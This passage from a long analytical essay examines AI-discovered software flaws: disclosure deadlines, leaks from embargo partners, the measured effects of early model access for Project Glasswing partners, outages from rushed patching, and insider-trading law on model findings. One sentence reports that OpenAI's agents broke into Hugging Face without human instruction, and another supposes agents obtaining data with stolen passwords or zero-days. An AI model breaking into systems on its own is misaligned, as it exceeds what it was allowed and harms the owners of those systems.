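Madhavapeddy also cites Google's annual *M-Trends* report on the average time between a patch and the first attack. It was about 63 days in 2018 and 2019, fell below zero in 2024 and is now minus seven days, which means that attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch.

The average covers only flaws that attackers eventually used, and a few that they had secretly exploited for months can lower it sharply. It therefore doesn't mean that attackers already know about most secret flaws. It is also compatible with the steady delay of two to five days in CISA's catalogue, which is a median and so hardly affected by a few extreme cases.

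Attackers sometimes act within hours of a flaw's disclosure. They first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after the public advisory, although nobody had published an exploit. For a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the first attempt came after 20 hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, advises defenders to assume that a full exploit may be circulating as soon as a software maker announces a patch.

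Both sides can use these numbers. Attacks came before the patch, so secrecy protected users less than the people keeping the secret supposed. But publication is dangerous for everyone who needs a week to update, because attacks also came within hours of the advisory.

### Leaks and thefts

Attackers can also learn of a flaw through a leak, without searching for it. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. Criminals and state hackers soon used it in two of the most damaging attacks on record. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals in May, and NotPetya spread from Ukraine in June, causing damage that the White House later put at $10 billion.

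Herr and colleagues noted that attackers had already found and used only one of the five serious flaws in the leak. They warned against reading much into this 20% rate, because nobody outside the NSA knew what else it held. The other four flaws became available to attackers through theft, not rediscovery. Clary criticized RAND's figures for covering the chance that somebody else finds a flaw but not the chance that somebody steals it.

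EternalBlue also shows that publication can be dangerous even after a patch is available. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, a month before the leak and 59 days before WannaCry. Many of the victims could have been safe if they had installed it.

Software makers have lost secrets too. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had read private entries in its bug tracker by using a password that a privileged user had also used on another site. The entries described 53 severe flaws. Mozilla had fixed 43 of them when the intruder read the entries, which left ten that could be useful in an attack. Mozilla believed the intruder had used at least one against Firefox users.

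Partners who receive early warnings may also leak them. Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases patches, so that they can prepare protections. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company from this programme for leaking. In July 2025 hackers began attacking SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, the day before a scheduled patch, and Microsoft investigated whether a partner had tipped them off. No leak has been confirmed in that case, but Microsoft then stopped giving some Chinese companies sample exploit code.

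Security vetting doesn't remove the risk from insiders. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. He did this over three years, far longer than any embargo.

The PHP embargo failed in less sinister ways. Nearly 100 vendors were taking part, according to a PHP Foundation board member quoted by Barnes. On 20 October a forum user who didn't know about the embargo posted the flaws' CVE numbers (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). The PHP team brought the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies kept circulating after the company deleted it. Chainguard's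 early release came at 07:41 UTC the next morning, more than six hours before the planned release.

It is less certain that attackers had a working exploit by then. The PHP security team had found none by the release. Amazon, which recorded the attempt on 17 October, couldn't tell whether it would have worked on real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026).

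### Fifty holders and two hundred

If every holder independently has a probability *p* of leaking in a given period, the chance of at least one leak among *n* holders is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table assumes a 1% risk per holder per year, spread evenly over the year.

| Holders | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 4% | 12% | 39% |
| 200 | 15% | 39% | 87% |

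Sharing a secret with 200 organisations for 90 days is about as risky as sharing it with 50 for a year. A custodian that wants to warn more organisations can therefore compensate by ending the secrecy sooner. This is a good reason for linux-distros, which has dozens of members, to limit secrecy to two weeks.

The 200 groups in Project Glasswing don't all hold the same findings. If each keeps a list of its own flaws, the 87% is the chance that at least one list leaks, and each leak exposes only one organisation's flaws. The calculation applies fully only when all the holders know about the same flaw, as the PHP vendors did.

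The 1% is an assumption, and the real risk surely varies a lot between holders. Ten careless holders with a 10% risk each are slightly more likely to leak something in a year (65%) than 100 careful ones with a 1% risk each (63%), so removing the weakest holders could help more than shortening the list at random.

Holders' risks also aren't independent, because one break-in at a shared supplier could expose several holders. For the same average risk, this makes the chance of at least one leak lower than in the table, because leaks tend to happen together. If all 200 holders keep the flaw on one shared platform, and that is the only weak point, the chance falls back to 1%, but a thief who breaks in gets everything at once.

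Attackers who know which companies have early access can concentrate on them, which raises every member's risk of a leak at the same time. One leak can also lead to another. Lorenc said he shipped Chainguard's fixes early partly because of the news that was already public.

### Users who patch last

Opponents of quick publication reply that a secret that might leak is still safer than one everybody knows. Attempts to exploit the flaws reached the millions within about a day of PHP's release on 21 October, according to Riley (2026) in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*. Nothing on that scale had happened during the embargo. A week later, Corvin reported that hackers linked to China were using the flaws to turn firewalls into backdoors.

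Many of the servers at risk had no simple way to update. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, used old versions that the PHP project no longer patches. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

Small organisations probably make up much of that half. A shop that hired a freelancer to build its website in 2019 may not know that the site runs PHP, let alone which version. Publishing the flaw on 11 August, when Calif reported it, would have exposed such a shop to attack for 71 more days, with no patch to install. A large company could at least have taken its site offline or written a rule to block the attack.

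Supporters of quick publication can answer that a longer embargo wouldn't protect the shop either. If its server will never receive a patch, secrecy only postpones the attack, unless someone replaces the server first. Help has to come from a hosting company or network provider, which needs early notice of the flaw, and a limited embargo like PHP's allows for that.

Better tools can mean that fewer people depend on that help. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, ran old versions of PHP for which no official patch existed. Mowshowitz reports that its founder, Brewster Kahle, said staff had used Claude to write their own fixes and had simulated attacks with models running on their own machines. The site was back online within 21 hours. This supports giving defenders access to capable models, though the Internet Archive also had skilled staff who could work through the night.

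### How long a secret is worth keeping

A simple comparison shows what the two sides would need to measure. Suppose that no patch exists yet. Let *q* be the chance that attackers already have the flaw, and let *s* be the share of users who would protect themselves promptly if they heard about it. While the flaw is secret, every user is exposed if attackers have it, so the expected harm is proportional to *q*. Once it is public, attackers certainly have it, but only the remaining 1 − *s* of users are exposed. Publication therefore does less harm when

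*q* > 1 − *s*

At first *q* is low, so secrecy is better. But *q* rises as other people search, hints spread and holders leak what they know. The table shows how long publication takes to become the better choice.

| Chance of attackers getting the flaw | 20% of users can protect themselves | 50% can | 80% can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 27 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| 5% a week | 31 weeks | 14 weeks | 4 weeks |
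| 15% a week | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 10 days |

The first row uses RAND's rate of rediscovery and ignores leaks. Long secrecy then does users little harm, which is why RAND's study encouraged supporters of government stockpiles. With a 5% weekly risk and half of users able to protect themselves, the useful period of secrecy is close to the traditional 90-day deadline. With a 15% risk, it is close to the 30 days that Anthropic and Project Zero are moving towards. Better tools for defenders shorten this period in every row, because more defenders can act on a warning.

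The comparison is somewhat biased towards publication because it assumes that attackers do as much harm with a secret flaw as with a public one. A spy agency with a secret flaw usually attacks a few chosen targets to avoid discovery, and mass attacks mostly come after publication. However, those few targets may be the ones that matter most, such as a power company or a foreign ministry.

A high rate of rediscovery in the first month would be the best evidence for ending secrecy quickly. Anthropic could help measure this rate by publishing how many of its 5,087 reports described flaws that somebody else reported within 30 days. It would need to count all its reports, since famous cases like PHP attract attention because several people found the flaw. Proof that attackers had working exploits during most embargoes would also strengthen the case, as would a high rate of leaks from groups of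 partners.

The case for longer secrecy would be stronger if separate models mostly found different flaws, if embargoed flaws usually stayed secret until they were patched, or if small organisations rarely acted on public warnings. Researchers can test some of this as Project Zero's deadline falls from 90 days to 30, by comparing how often attackers exploit the flaws it reports, both before and after publication, and how many makers release a patch in time.

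## Did early access protect the public or mainly the partners?

Letting a developer choose who learns about flaws first is much easier to justify if the partners' patches protect many people outside the programme than if the partners mainly secure their own systems while everyone else waits. The evidence so far suggests that the partners found and published many more flaws than they would have without the model. Nobody has yet shown that attackers harmed fewer people as a result.

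### Comparing partners with the firms Anthropic excludes

The fullest study is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk collected all 177,104 vulnerabilities publicly disclosed from January 2024 to October 2026 and matched each to the firms whose products it affects. He counts 13 firms as partners: the 11 that Anthropic named at the launch, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May.

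Mosk compared the partners with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic has barred from all its models since September 2025. Counting only the partners' flaws before and after April 2026 would not be enough, because many other firms were also finding more flaws. Anthropic also bars Russian firms, but few of them publish flaws in the international system. Including nine Russian firms added only ten flaws and did not change the result.

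Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose that a partner's published flaws rise from 100 to 300 after the launch, while an excluded firm's rise from 100 to 120. The excluded firm's growth suggests that the partner would have reached 120 without access, and that access raised the number from 120 to 300, an increase of 150%. The method works if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. They can start at different levels. Before the launch, the average partner published 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm published 0.6.

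The Chinese firms had weaker AI models of their own. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The study therefore estimates what access to Mythos added for firms that would otherwise have used weaker AI tools.

### More flaws published, including serious ones

Early access increased the partners' disclosures by an estimated 120% or so from April to September 2026, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month (95% confidence interval roughly 40% to 240%). Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those with above-median potential damage, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that a stranger could exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled.

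AI models find memory errors most easily, because a crash confirms them. But reports of flaws that can't be found without understanding what the software is meant to do, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much. The partners also don't seem to have been clearing out old reports, because the median time between reserving a CVE number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

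Mosk repeated the comparison in several ways. The table converts the results to percentages.

| Comparison | Change in partners' published flaws |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms, to September 2026 | +120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | about +90% |
| Allowing for the partners' own long-term growth | +99% |
| Separating out the effect of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
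| 26 large firms outside China, to May 2026 | +40% |
| An imaginary launch one year earlier | −3% |

The last row is reassuring because the comparison found no large effect when nothing had happened. The row for Opus 4.6 is less reassuring. Anyone outside the barred countries could use that model from February, and the partners were already about 57% ahead of the Chinese firms from that month. Some of that lead came from Mythos, which the launch partners had by March, but some probably came from access to American AI in general.

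The 26 large firms outside China could also use public American models, so comparing them with the partners comes closer to isolating what Mythos added. The estimate of 40% is only weakly significant, and it covers only the two months after the launch because some of these firms may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the project in June. At least one of them, Cloudflare, had access earlier. Anthropic described it in May as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs. If other firms among the 26 were unnamed partners, the true effect could be larger than 40%.

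The raw monthly averages for individual firms show where the growth happened.

| Firm | Named at the launch? | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | Yes | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | Yes | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Yes | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | No | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Cloudflare | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
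| Huawei | No, barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Microsoft and Google account for about 70% of the partners' increase since June, so most of the extra flaws were in products with huge numbers of users. That is good for the public. But Oracle's count grew more than any launch partner's, and its July update alone fixed 1,449 flaws (Carrier Management, 2026). The public counts don't show whether Oracle used Mythos or models that anyone could buy.

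Outsiders also found many of the extra flaws in the partners' products. Before it had access, the average partner published 4 flaws a month credited to its own team, and afterwards it published 32. Reports credited to people outside the firm rose from 18 to 54, a larger increase in absolute terms. Some of those people worked for Anthropic or another partner, but most independent researchers had only public models.

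### Repairs kept pace, and attacks did not clearly fall

The partners fixed the flaws reported to them about as quickly as before. Mosk used the Zero Day Initiative's records of when it told makers about flaws and when the fixes came out, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% relative to other makers. Linux distributions, whose security teams didn't have the model, still took a median of one day to ship a fix once a partner's flaw was public. But the partners were slow even before they had access, when they fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days. These records also leave out any flaw still being kept secret until a fix was ready.

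Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' published flaws within a month. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the two-thirds drop in the share doesn't mean that the danger fell by two-thirds. For example, if attackers exploit 7 of a maker's 500 published flaws, the share is 1.4%. If the maker then publishes 1,400 flaws and attackers still exploit 7, the share falls to 0.5%, but customers are no safer.

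Some of that fall is almost automatic. Many zero-days become public because somebody catches an attacker using them, whereas a model that reads code mostly finds flaws that nobody has used. Publishing many more of these unused flaws lowers the exploited share even if attackers lose nothing. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established. Over three months, it was no longer statistically significant compared with the Chinese firms, but it was compared with the 26 large firms outside China.

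The numbers are also too small to rule out a benefit or a harm. By the study's standard errors, the number of partners' flaws exploited within three months could have fallen by as much as two thirds or risen by nearly 40%. A benefit could also take longer to appear, because before the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer.

Publishing more did give attackers more material. The number of partners' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, which increases the risk for anyone who installs patches late. The comparison could also make displaced attacks look like prevented ones. If hackers gave up on a partner's products and broke into an excluded firm's routers instead, the partners' record would improve relative to the excluded firms', but the public would gain nothing.

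### Outside researchers moved to other firms' code

Independent researchers earn fees and credit by finding flaws in companies' software. When a partner's own team started finding those flaws with Mythos, outsiders had fewer left to discover. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had at least one credited finding in 2024 and compared them by how much of their work had been on the partners' code.

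After the launch, researchers who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than they would have without the new competition. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other makers outside China, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Early access therefore seems to have shifted some human effort to firms that didn't have the model.

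That help was small compared with what the partners gained. Before the launch, researchers who did most of their work on partners' code each found about one flaw every four years in the products of other makers outside China. If all 981 researchers raised that rate to two and a half times its earlier level, those makers would together get about 28 more reports a month. A single partner's own team added as many. The makers who received the reports also had to fix the flaws without Mythos.

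The 57% estimate is also uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from about 7% to 80%, and these researchers' finds in partners' code had already been gradually declining during 2025. The safest conclusion for an excluded firm is that outside researchers won't abandon it and may give it more attention, but they can't replace a model that searches its whole codebase.

### Flaws that never reach the public record

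Mosk's study counts only published flaws, so it leaves out those that partners found and kept secret. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the project's first weeks. It withheld most of the details to protect users. By the end of September, the 13 partners in the study had published roughly 6,900 more flaws than they would have at their earlier rate. That figure includes minor flaws and flaws that outsiders reported.

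The gap between these figures doesn't measure how many flaws remain unpatched. The 10,000 came from more firms, and some may be less serious than first rated. In open-source code, reviewers agreed with the model's high or critical rating for 62.4% of the findings they checked. If the same proportion held for the partners, about 6,200 of the 10,000 would keep that rating. Partners may also have fixed many flaws in their own servers without telling the public, since customers had nothing to install. This would explain why Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but published no flaws in April or May.

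Private repairs like these still protect the people who use a partner's service. Anthropic says Mythos Preview also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. But a bank without access gains nothing from that. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the launch partners, published no flaws in the study period, so its benefits from the project don't appear in the data.

China's disclosure rules also limit what the study can detect. The rules were the same before and after the launch, so they shouldn't distort a comparison of growth rates unless officials began to enforce them differently. Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese makers published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46, and outside researchers received credit for more flaws in Chinese products. But if Chinese firms found thousands of flaws with domestic models and told only the ministry,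 the study would miss those discoveries and overstate what Mythos did.

### Microsoft's backlog in May

ProPublica obtained a recording of a mid-May internal Microsoft meeting that shows how large a partner's hidden stock of bugs could be. Mythos was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, and a manager described the effort to catch up as "a mad dash". The company had found hundreds of critical or important bugs in products such as Microsoft 365, Teams and Copilot, and most were still unpatched.

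About 50 full-time employees had access to the model. An engineering manager told them to assume that the rest of the world would have caught up by 31 May. The team working on SharePoint planned to fix critical bugs first, start on important ones in August, and then turn to roughly 300 moderate ones. The plan did not mention low-severity bugs.

The head start lasted longer than Microsoft feared, because Fable 5 came with safeguards. But the open-weight GLM 5.3 arrived around when the SharePoint team was due to start on its important bugs. Everyone who ran SharePoint on their own servers still had those bugs and, unlike Microsoft, didn't know about them.

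Fixing the worst flaws first is normal, but it may work less well against AI. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that an attacker can chain four low-level flaws into a severe one. Microsoft replied that its risk assessments have long taken chaining into account. It declined to say how many bugs it had patched since the meeting, though its monthly updates grew from just over 200 fixes in June to more than 600 in July.

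Microsoft has far more engineers than most software makers. The volunteers who maintain open-source software have a worse backlog. By November, only about 12% of Anthropic's reports to them had known patches.

### Whether the partners needed a restricted model

Project Glasswing gave its partners a new model, usage credits and a strong reason to look for flaws at the same time. The extra searching might have produced much of the benefit even with older models. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence with this possibility in mind.

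Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The tests mostly measure how well models write exploits, and Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a large advance in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply.

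Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is a counterexample. Its maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. This suggests that software makers who use public models thoroughly can find much of what Mythos would, although Mythos may add more elsewhere because curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world.

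VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more sceptical. The security company could attribute only 442 published flaws to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks on two of them. The low count is a good reason not to judge the project by Anthropic's tens of thousands of unconfirmed candidates. But the count covers only Anthropic's own reports, not flaws that Microsoft or Google found in their own products.

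If the advance was mainly in writing exploits, Anthropic had good reason to keep the model from attackers, but a weaker reason to exclude so many defenders. Giving every major software maker credits for public models might have uncovered many of the same flaws, though the makers would have had to sort through more false alarms than Mythos Preview produces.

Discoveries spread well beyond the partners. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 5,649 flaws published by all organisations in April, 17,001 in October and 17,223 in November. Between June and September, the 13 partners in Mosk's study accounted for only about a fifth of the increase over 2025. Organisations that joined in June may have contributed, but Epoch AI (2026) notes that the jump may also partly reflect wider interest in looking for bugs.

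### The cost of patching in a hurry

Every new fix also changes a working system. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) recounts that outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and the US aviation regulator within about a week in mid-November. Banks and the NSA reportedly blamed rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some of these patches were causing system failures.

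The causes of the outages are not settled. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that US officials and security experts considered hurried patching a likely factor, while the director of national intelligence saw no indication that the outages were related. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said such failures can happen because companies install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing, and those patches change components that everything else depends on.

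The more fixes a company installs, the more likely it is that one will break something important. Microsoft's November update fixed 1,252 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a breakage for a company that installs all of them. The chance of at least one breakage then rises from about 6% with 63 fixes to about 71% with 1,252. Few companies use every Microsoft product, but most also install updates from dozens of other makers.

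Most of this work turns out to be unnecessary, though nobody knows in advance which part. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck knew of 1,363 flaws that attackers had exploited, about 1.4% of the 100,000 published in 2026 by mid-November. An operator with enough staff can test the urgent patches first and leave the rest for later. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix bugs that Mythos had found, which a community bank could not do. Outsiders without the money to test patches therefore have to either install them untested and risk an outage, or wait and risk an attack.

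Project Glasswing is only partly to blame for this. By November many companies were using public models to find flaws, and attackers would have found some of them if defenders had not. A head start could have reduced the rush by spreading the fixes over more months. But when thousands of organisations receive the fixes only as the head start ends, most of the testing and installation happens at the worst time. The pressure might ease, since Linus Torvalds saw signs in November that the flood of patches had peaked, but shorter disclosure deadlines from January will add to it.

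### Which answers the evidence supports

The evidence supports giving the makers of widely used software early access to capable models. They published many more serious flaws without taking longer to fix them, and attackers don't appear to have exploited the additional flaws. These results support Anthropic's case only for partners whose patches reach many other people, and they aren't evidence that it chose the right firms or should have limited access so tightly.

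The evidence supports leaving flaws to the software makers just as strongly, because outsiders benefited mostly through their patches. But Microsoft's backlog is a reason not to rely on makers alone. Microsoft had the model, the staff and a deadline, yet it had left most of its serious findings unpatched in mid-May. This favours a custodian or a public auditor, who would have no product to protect and could at least check how long such findings wait. The lack of any clear rise in exploited flaws gives only limited support to quick publication, because the partners mostly published flaws together with patches, which is much safer than publishing before a patch exists.

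Three sets of data would do most to settle whether the public benefited:

- **The undisclosed stock.** Each partner could publish the number of its confirmed findings that are still unpatched, by severity and age. If the partners had fixed nearly all of May's 10,000 flaws before GLM 5.3 came out, the head start did its job.
- **Patch installation.** Microsoft, Google and Apple can estimate how many machines run each version of their software. The share that had the patch when a comparable model became public would show how many users the head start reached in time.
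- **Harm at non-partners.** Insurers and incident response firms could report how often attackers got in through products whose makers had no early access, before and after April 2026. A rise there would suggest that attackers had changed targets.

Anthropic could also make the next expansion easier to study. When more qualified organisations apply than it can admit at once, it could choose the order by lottery and give researchers the list in confidence. The researchers could then compare similar firms that got the model at different times, instead of comparing Microsoft with a Chinese router maker.

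## Who may trade on what a model finds about markets and companies

The main argument for giving defenders a head start is that their patches protect other people. That argument doesn't apply to traders, because a market insight gives people nothing to fix and is profitable only while others don't know it. Anyone who wants to let some people trade first has to argue that the trading itself does some good.

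Knowledge of a software flaw can also be a market insight. A listed company's share price can fall when the public learns of a flaw in its product, or when a developer releases a model that threatens its business.

### Hirshleifer's corn

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge means knowing early what everyone will see in time, such as next year's weather or the falling sales that a retailer's next quarterly report will reveal. Discovery means finding something that would stay hidden unless somebody looked, such as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

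In his worked example, identical people each have 100 units of corn now and will get 200 next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim that pays one unit if the harvest is good costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim that pays one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

Suppose one person learns that the harvest will be good. She sells her 80 bad-harvest claims, which she knows are worthless, for 80 × 0.5 = 40 units, and buys 40 / 0.3 = 133 more good-harvest claims. She will have 333 units next year instead of 200. The total harvest is the same, so the extra 133 units come from her neighbours. If everyone had learned the news at the same time, prices would have changed at once and each person would still have had 200.

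She can do better by speculating. Everything she owns is worth 200 units, enough to buy 667 good-harvest claims at 0.3 each. After buying them, she tells everyone the news, the price rises to 0.5, and her claims are worth 333 units. Hirshleifer noted that such a trader has a strong incentive to publicise the information after placing the bet.

Information creates value when people can change what they produce. Suppose each person can also give up one unit today to add 25 units to a good harvest or 24 to a bad one. At the original prices, claims to the extra good-harvest units are worth 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 and claims to the extra bad-harvest units are worth 24 × 0.5 = 12, so everyone prepares for a bad harvest. If a good harvest is publicly announced, they all switch, and each gets 25 units that would not otherwise have existed. But if only one person knows, even she prepares for a bad harvest,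 because she can sell her bad-harvest claims for 12 before anyone else finds out.

Patching a flaw, like switching crops, puts knowledge to productive use. Some informed trading is useful too, because share prices can guide production. For example, a falling share price can deter a bank from lending to a failing retailer. But a trader's profit doesn't measure how useful the trade is. A fund that learns a company's results an hour early could make millions without improving any decision outside the market.

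### The American and European tests

US securities laws do not expressly prohibit trading on material nonpublic information (Sadeghi and Riely, 2022). Courts derived the ban from a general rule against fraud, so a trader is usually liable only if they breached a duty to someone. Under the classical theory, a company's insiders owe that duty to its shareholders. The misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan* in 1997, covers outsiders who secretly use information in breach of a duty to its source. Agreeing to keep information confidential can create such a duty.

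The information must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may not happen, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans trading on inside information even when the trader breaches no duty. Inside information is precise, not public, related to a security or its issuer, and likely to have a significant effect on the price if published. The ban applies to anyone who has such information and knows or ought to know that it is inside information. It covers securities traded on European venues, including the shares of many large US companies, even when the trader is outside Europe.

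| Who trades, and on what | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A fund, on a model's inference from public data | Legal | Generally legal |
| An employee or partner bound to secrecy, on a material flaw | Illegal | Illegal |
| An independent finder, on a flaw in a product it bought | Mostly legal | Unsettled, and riskier |
| An employee or partner bound to secrecy, on a coming model release | Illegal if material | Illegal if the price effect is significant |
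| The developer itself, in other companies' shares before its release | No clear ban | Probably illegal if the price effect is significant |

### When a model reads public data

The law is clearest when a model works only from public data. A fund can give a model a retailer's filings, shipping records and satellite pictures of its car parks, and trade on the answer. Mitts and Talley (2019) note in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* that US courts have largely rejected a "level playing field" as a goal of securities law. The EU regulation's preamble also accepts trading on research and estimates based on public data. Neither US nor EU law requires a fund to use only models that its competitors can also use.

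The answer changes if someone supplied the data in confidence. A law firm that asks a model to review a merger agreement reveals the merger to any of the developer's employees who can read the request. If one of them buys the target's shares, the misappropriation theory of insider trading applies.

Liability may also depend on how an AI agent gets its data. In *SEC v. Dorozhko*, a hacker allegedly read a company's unreleased earnings and bet against its shares. The appeals court held in 2009 that lying about one's identity to get information is deceptive, but that exploiting a weakness in code might be "mere theft". An agent that logs in with a stolen password could therefore expose its user to a securities fraud charge, but if it used a zero-day, prosecutors might have only computer-crime law. This distinction is awkward because models are so good at finding zero-days.

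Fraud also requires a guilty state of mind. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace that requirement if an agent commits a financial crime that no person intended. Such a crime is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human instruction.

Research based on public sources can still raise concerns when traders are waiting for its publication. Until 2013, Thomson Reuters sold early access to the University of Michigan's consumer-confidence index. High-speed traders received it at 9:54:58, other paying clients at 9:55 and the public at 10:00. In July 2013, the company suspended the two-second advantage during an investigation by New York's attorney general. The economists Grace Xing Hu, Jun Pan and Jiang Wang later found that prices had adjusted within 200 milliseconds of the first release.

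This means anyone who traded even a second later got a fair price, and only those on the other side of the first trades lost out. But the benefit was tiny too, since getting the information two seconds sooner doesn't help a factory plan its output. If an AI developer published a closely watched forecast, selling a preview would raise the same problem. In Europe the unpublished forecast might be inside information, because the regulation's preamble makes an exception for publications that the market routinely expects.

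### The bet against St. Jude Medical

In 2016 MedSec, a small security company, believed it had found serious flaws in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters Capital, a hedge fund that specialises in short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). Muddy Waters built a large short position and published the claims on 25 August. St. Jude's shares quickly fell by about 8%, so a short position of $10 million would have gained about $800,000.

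St. Jude disputed the claims and sued. It released a patch the following January, 137 days after the announcement. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had confirmed weaknesses in the transmitter that patients kept at home. Muddy Waters had withheld the technical details, which reduced the danger, but anyone wanting to attack a pacemaker now knew which make to examine.

Mitts and Talley conclude that someone who finds a real flaw, trades on it and then exposes it faces little scrutiny under US law, because they owe the company no duty and spread no false information. Mitts and Talley still consider such trading worse than ordinary informed trading. An analyst who discovers falling sales doesn't cause them, whereas exposing a flaw can create a danger that might otherwise never have arisen and show less skilled attackers where to look.

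A defender of the trade can argue that somebody has to pay for examining neglected products. MedSec's pay depended on how well the trade did, and the flaws it found were real. But the profit came from the fall in the share price, which gave Muddy Waters a reason to announce the flaws before a patch existed, the worst time for patients.

### Options trading before breaches

Mitts and Talley also looked for signs that people trade on data breaches before companies announce them. They studied put options, which give the holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100 and a put to sell it at $100 costs $3. If the share falls 8% to $92, the put is worth at least $8, a gain of 167%. A short seller would earn 8%, so someone who knew about a breach might prefer puts.

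Of 4,580 breaches from 2010 to 2015, Mitts and Talley matched 145 to listed companies. Only about 50 of those had enough options data and enough similar companies for a comparison.

| Comparison | Puts outstanding | Puts traded |
|---|---|---|
| Breached companies against similar ones, two months before the announcement | about 2 times as many | about 3.6 times as many |
| Change from each company's own earlier level, relative to similar companies | +30% to +38% | +26% to +43% |

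These figures are converted from the study's logarithms. Mitts and Talley report the first row as 15% and 79%, but they calculate those percentages by dividing by the average logarithm, which understates the difference. The second row is more believable because it accounts for companies that always attract many puts. Even in that row, the gap in trading came mostly from a decline at the comparison companies rather than a rise at the breached ones.

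In *Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets*, Piccotti and Wang (2019) found similar patterns starting about three and nine months before breach announcements. Both studies support the suspicion that some traders know about breaches early, but neither identifies those traders. They could be hackers, people the hackers tipped off, or the companies' own staff.

### Could a Glasswing partner trade on a flaw?

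Most flaws would fail the test of materiality. If a flaw has a 2% chance of leading to a breach that cuts the share price by 8%, its expected effect is 0.16%, which is less than shares often move in a day. Investors can't have considered each of the 1,252 flaws in Microsoft's November update important. But a single flaw in a medical company's main product could be material, and so could the knowledge that a software maker has hundreds of serious bugs it can't fix in time. The partners had found so many serious flaws by late May that some partners may well have had material information.

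An Anthropic employee who traded on a material flaw would clearly breach a duty to Anthropic, and a partner's employee would breach one to the partner. It is much less clear whether the partner itself would breach a duty by trading on a flaw it found in another company's product. The partner would be the source of its own information, so whether it deceived anyone would depend on what it had promised Anthropic.

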